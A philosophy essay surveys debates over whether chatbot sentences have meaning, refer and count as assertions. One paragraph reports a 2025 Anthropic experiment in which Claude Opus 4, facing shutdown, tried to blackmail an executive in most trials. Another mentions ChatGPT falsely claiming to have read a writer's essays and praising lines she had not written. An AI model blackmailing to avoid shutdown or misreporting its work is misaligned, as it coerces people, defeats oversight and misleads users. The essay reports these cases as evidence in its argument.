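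Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention also makes premise 2 harder to defend. The activity for "rabbit" that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to end its couplet with that word looks like an inner representation connected to behaviour. They could reply that the activity represents only the word, not the animal. But then they would need to explain why the activity for Texas, which leads the model from Dallas to Austin, also represents only a word.

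### Do we only pretend that chatbots' sentences mean something?

People learn true things from chatbots every day, which is surprising if chatbots' sentences are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. If you ask which mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, you interpret the reply as if a competent English speaker had written it. You assume that "bat" stands for the animal because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and false. This pretence is useful, but on their view there is no fact about what the word means when the chatbot produces it.

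Stone and Stojnić object that we need real meanings to explain what chatbots get wrong. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT claimed to be reading "every word" of her essays and praised lines she had not written. To say that these claims were false, we have to take them to mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the claims would have been false if a person had made them. That could describe the mistake, but it seems simpler to say that the sentences were false. Stone and Stojnić also stress that calling a chatbot's sentences meaningful neither praises the chatbot nor implies that it has a mind.

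### Can words keep their reference without the speaker's help?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants might happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like this sentence, but nobody would have said anything about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke, who is taking a logic class, might text the sentence to someone after reading it in an unreliable article. He would be wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but his claim would still be about Peano, even though he knows nothing true about Peano that would distinguish him from Gödel.

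Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism, the theory that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, to explain the difference. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article might use the name in the same way. It receives only strings of symbols, but their history connects them to the world, whether or not the model has information about it.

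Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models' words refer depends on whether models belong to our linguistic community in the relevant sense, and they do not claim to have proved that the words do refer. The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, you are not talking about the emperor when you call your pet. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, but say it could be as slight as a child's implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether a model can have that intention.

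Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak as others do is not enough, because ambiguous words require more specific intentions. For example, millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a bank's chatbot tells one of these people his credit score, the name might refer to a famous boxer instead, because the boxer appears more often in the training text.

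But the conversation usually makes clear whom a chatbot is writing about. When discussing the word "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves make an exception for output that relies on what a user has just written. Chatbots nearly always respond to something a user has written, so this exception could cover much of their output.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, attacks a different part of the argument by denying that a word's history generally explains what it refers to. If he is right, Mandelkern and Linzen need another reason for thinking that models' words refer. Millière and Buckner report that several philosophers have tried to explain reference without appealing to the speaker's intention. Koch argues that engineers built models to continue existing patterns of use, and that this design takes the place of the intention in Kripke's account. Pepp thinks that mechanical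 repetition can be enough for a word to refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the view that a language model's text inherits its meaning much as a photocopy does. They accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because it preserves what the author wrote. But they imagine a community that writes the same sentences as we do and means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights and write the same replies, so its output does not seem to depend on what the training text means.

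Externalists can accept that two models could be the same inside and still mean different things, because they think this is possible for people. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person there could have been just like a person here in every relevant way, yet each would have used "water" to mean the liquid on her own planet. The imagined community therefore does not show that either model's words are meaningless.

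Inheritance from earlier speakers cannot easily explain how new names refer, though. Millière and Buckner mention that models can draw a picture with typed characters and invent names for its parts. No earlier speaker gave those names a reference, so a model that uses them successfully must have contributed something itself.

For established words, the externalist case seems to me to need less than its critics suppose.

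Even so, the argument concerns only the model's words. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a word could refer to a bridge without the model itself referring to one, let alone telling anyone about it.

### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. This works for small talk. But when the other islander needs help against a bear, the octopus fails, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

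The octopus's failure is a poor guide to what models can do, because the octopus had read only two people's messages. Chatbots have read a great deal about bears and can give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice does not show that a model knows what a bear is. But that reply is about meaning, as the symbol grounding problem is, and the octopus's failure does not support it.

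Models also seem to learn more from text than the thought experiment suggests. In an experiment described by Van Duijn and colleagues, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written as text. The model could then use other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

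In 2021, Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means involving chance. They argued that a model strings words together according to how likely they are to co-occur, and that readers supply the meaning because they cannot help interpreting sentences in a language they know. The label is misleading if it suggests that models only repeat what they have read. Readers also have to interpret what people write, so their need to interpret a text does not show that it has no meaning of its own.

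### Images, tools and live data

Unlike the octopus, which could only read messages, many current models also process images, search the web and run programs. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can no longer open it. This failure gives the model feedback on its use of "file" and "delete" that does not depend on anyone's description.

They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text and changes its weights only if engineers later train it on the results. They know of no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents the words.

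Live data also makes a model more like older systems whose sentences puzzle few people. A railway sign that reads "The 9:15 is late" is meaningful because its designers decided how it should express information about the trains. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots differ because they generally have no such information to express, and no designer chose what each sentence should convey. A chatbot connected to a traffic service has information to express, but its designers still haven't chosen its words.

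### The case for full language users

Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that advanced language models are full users of language, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with conversation, not with how the models work. For example, someone asks for the capital of Spain, and the model answers that it is Madrid. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that we reliably recognise when people answer questions, and should trust the same practice with models. On this argument, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so our reason to think that a model answers is also a reason to think that it has them.

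Opponents of Cappelen and Dever can reverse the argument. If answering requires beliefs and intentions, anyone who doubts that models have these should also doubt that models answer. We also say that a blood test "found" an infection or that a calculator "gave the answer" without supposing that either has a mind. Cappelen and Dever can reply that models respond to follow-up questions, objections and changes of subject, which a calculator cannot do. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but their case then depends on how well models do these things, and not just on how we talk about models.

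### What does it take to assert something?

To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true. Philosophers disagree about what else assertion requires, but they most often cite belief or knowledge, intention, and answerability.

**Belief or knowledge.** A liar asserts something she does not believe, so asserting cannot require believing what you say. Many philosophers think the rule is that you should assert only what you believe or know. You can break this rule and still make an assertion, as you can break a speed limit and still be driving. But perhaps the rule can apply only to something capable of belief. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activity, but that these probes did worse than chance on the statements' negations. So the probes had not found anything that deserves to be called belief, though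 their failure does not show that the model has no beliefs.

**Intention.** Stone and Stojnić argue that training rewards models for producing text that people rate highly, not for communicating any particular claim. They also think that intending something involves a commitment that limits what you consider afterwards, and they doubt that models make one. But we can't tell what a trained model does just from what its training rewards. A model that prepares for a later word and chooses the words before it to fit has at least something like a plan, though planning a word is much less than planning to inform someone.

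If you tell a driver that the bridge is closed, she can ask how you know, and blame you if you made it up. Chatbots can give reasons, withdraw claims and apologise, but Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter must also be open to sanctions from those it talks to, and that current models are not. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling fits the view that a chatbot can speak on behalf of the people who run it.

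In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) set a higher standard for language in general. They see it as something people do together, with bodies and with something to lose, so that even a playful exchange with a baby is closer to language than a chatbot's grammatical sentences. This describes an important difference between people and models. But a person who makes an idle remark to a stranger still asserts something, even with almost nothing at stake. Birhane and McGann could reply that the speaker is the kind of being for whom things matter, even if this remark does not. That would make models very different from human speakers, but showing that models cannot assert anything would take a further argument.

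The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an intermediate category that resembles assertion in some ways but requires less of the speaker.

### Can a model intend to change someone's mind?

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) grants that models' sentences have their conventional meanings. He takes no position on whether models have intentions in general, but denies that they can have intentions about mental states. On his preferred account of assertion, which builds on Grice's, you assert that the bridge is closed only if you intend your hearer to believe it because she recognises your intention. That requires a theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe, want and intend.

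Tiehen argues that models lack this ability because they cannot understand causes. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that statistics alone cannot establish what causes what. In church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This correlation could arise because prayer causes rain, or because people pray during droughts and rain tends to follow droughts, as the economists who studied the records believe. Tiehen thinks that understanding minds means knowing how beliefs and desires cause actions, so a system that cannot grasp causes cannot understand minds.

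But models learn from explanations by people who already understand causes, including reports of experiments, and not just from tables of rainfall and prayers. Tiehen could reply that these explanations are no use to a model without a concept of cause, but Pearl's result does not settle whether a model could acquire that concept from text. A model also does more than observe correlations when it changes a line of code and gets back the result.

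Tests of theory of mind provide a more direct objection. In one test, Alice saves a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. When asked where Alice would look for it, GPT-4 correctly named the original folder. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about long chains of mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, compared with 82% for adults.

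Tiehen replies that people have to infer mental states from behaviour, whereas models train on text that already contains words such as "believes" and can learn how these words go together. Van Duijn and colleagues lend his caution some support, reporting that small changes in wording can lead models into errors, such as attributing a false belief to a character who saw the object being moved.

Experiments on language models' internal activity are evidence that the models track more than words. In two small models, probes could separately identify what a character believed and what was true. Changing the internal activity changed the models' answers, even on kinds of task the probes had not been trained on. This suggests that the models represent beliefs and use those representations, but it does not show that they understand how beliefs cause actions.

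Tiehen also argues that a model with a theory of mind would use it to get what it wants, for example by lying or making threats. He says regular lies or blackmail would be much better evidence of this than test scores. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the situation to leave it few other options, and stories about blackmail are common in training text. Still, a threat works only by changing what someone believes and wants, so this is the kind of behaviour Tiehen asked for.

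Tiehen's standard for assertion may be too high. Most three-year-olds fail tests like the one about Alice's photo, but a three-year-old who says that the dog has eaten her sandwich has surely asserted something. Either children that age understand more about minds than these tests show, or assertion requires less than he thinks.

### One sentence from four sources

Suppose that the bridge really is closed today, and that the driver hears or reads "The bridge is closed" from four sources. A parrot repeats it because its owner often says it. The highway authority plays a recording. One chatbot answers from memory, because the bridge was closed for repairs when its training text was written. Another has just checked a traffic service, found the code for a closure and put it into words. Most of the verdicts below apply an account to cases that its authors do not discuss:

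| Question | Parrot | Recording | Chatbot answering from memory | Chatbot with traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence have a literal meaning? (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Perhaps, as a copy | Yes, from the authority | No | No |
| Do the words refer to the bridge? (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Probably not | Yes | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Has the source learned what the words mean? (Bender and Koller) | No | No | No | Unclear |
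| Has the source answered the driver? (Cappelen and Dever) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone asserted that the bridge is closed? (Tiehen) | No | Yes, the authority | No | No |
| Who is answerable if it is false? | Nobody | The authority | Perhaps the company | Perhaps the company |

Checking the traffic data matters most to whether the driver gains knowledge. The chatbot that says from memory that the bridge is closed is right only by luck, since it would have said the same if the bridge had reopened. The chatbot that checks the data would then have given a different answer. But a fuel gauge also gives a different reading when the tank is full, and it doesn't assert anything. So checking the data gives the driver a better reason to believe the sentence, but it doesn't show that the chatbot intended to inform her.

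The driver could learn more by asking whether cyclists can still cross. The chatbot with traffic data can check again, find that the closure applies only to cars, and correct its first reply. The parrot and the recording can only repeat themselves, and a fuel gauge cannot answer a follow-up question either. By answering her question and correcting itself, the chatbot does part of what we expect of someone who is answerable for an assertion, even if only the company can be held liable for a mistake.
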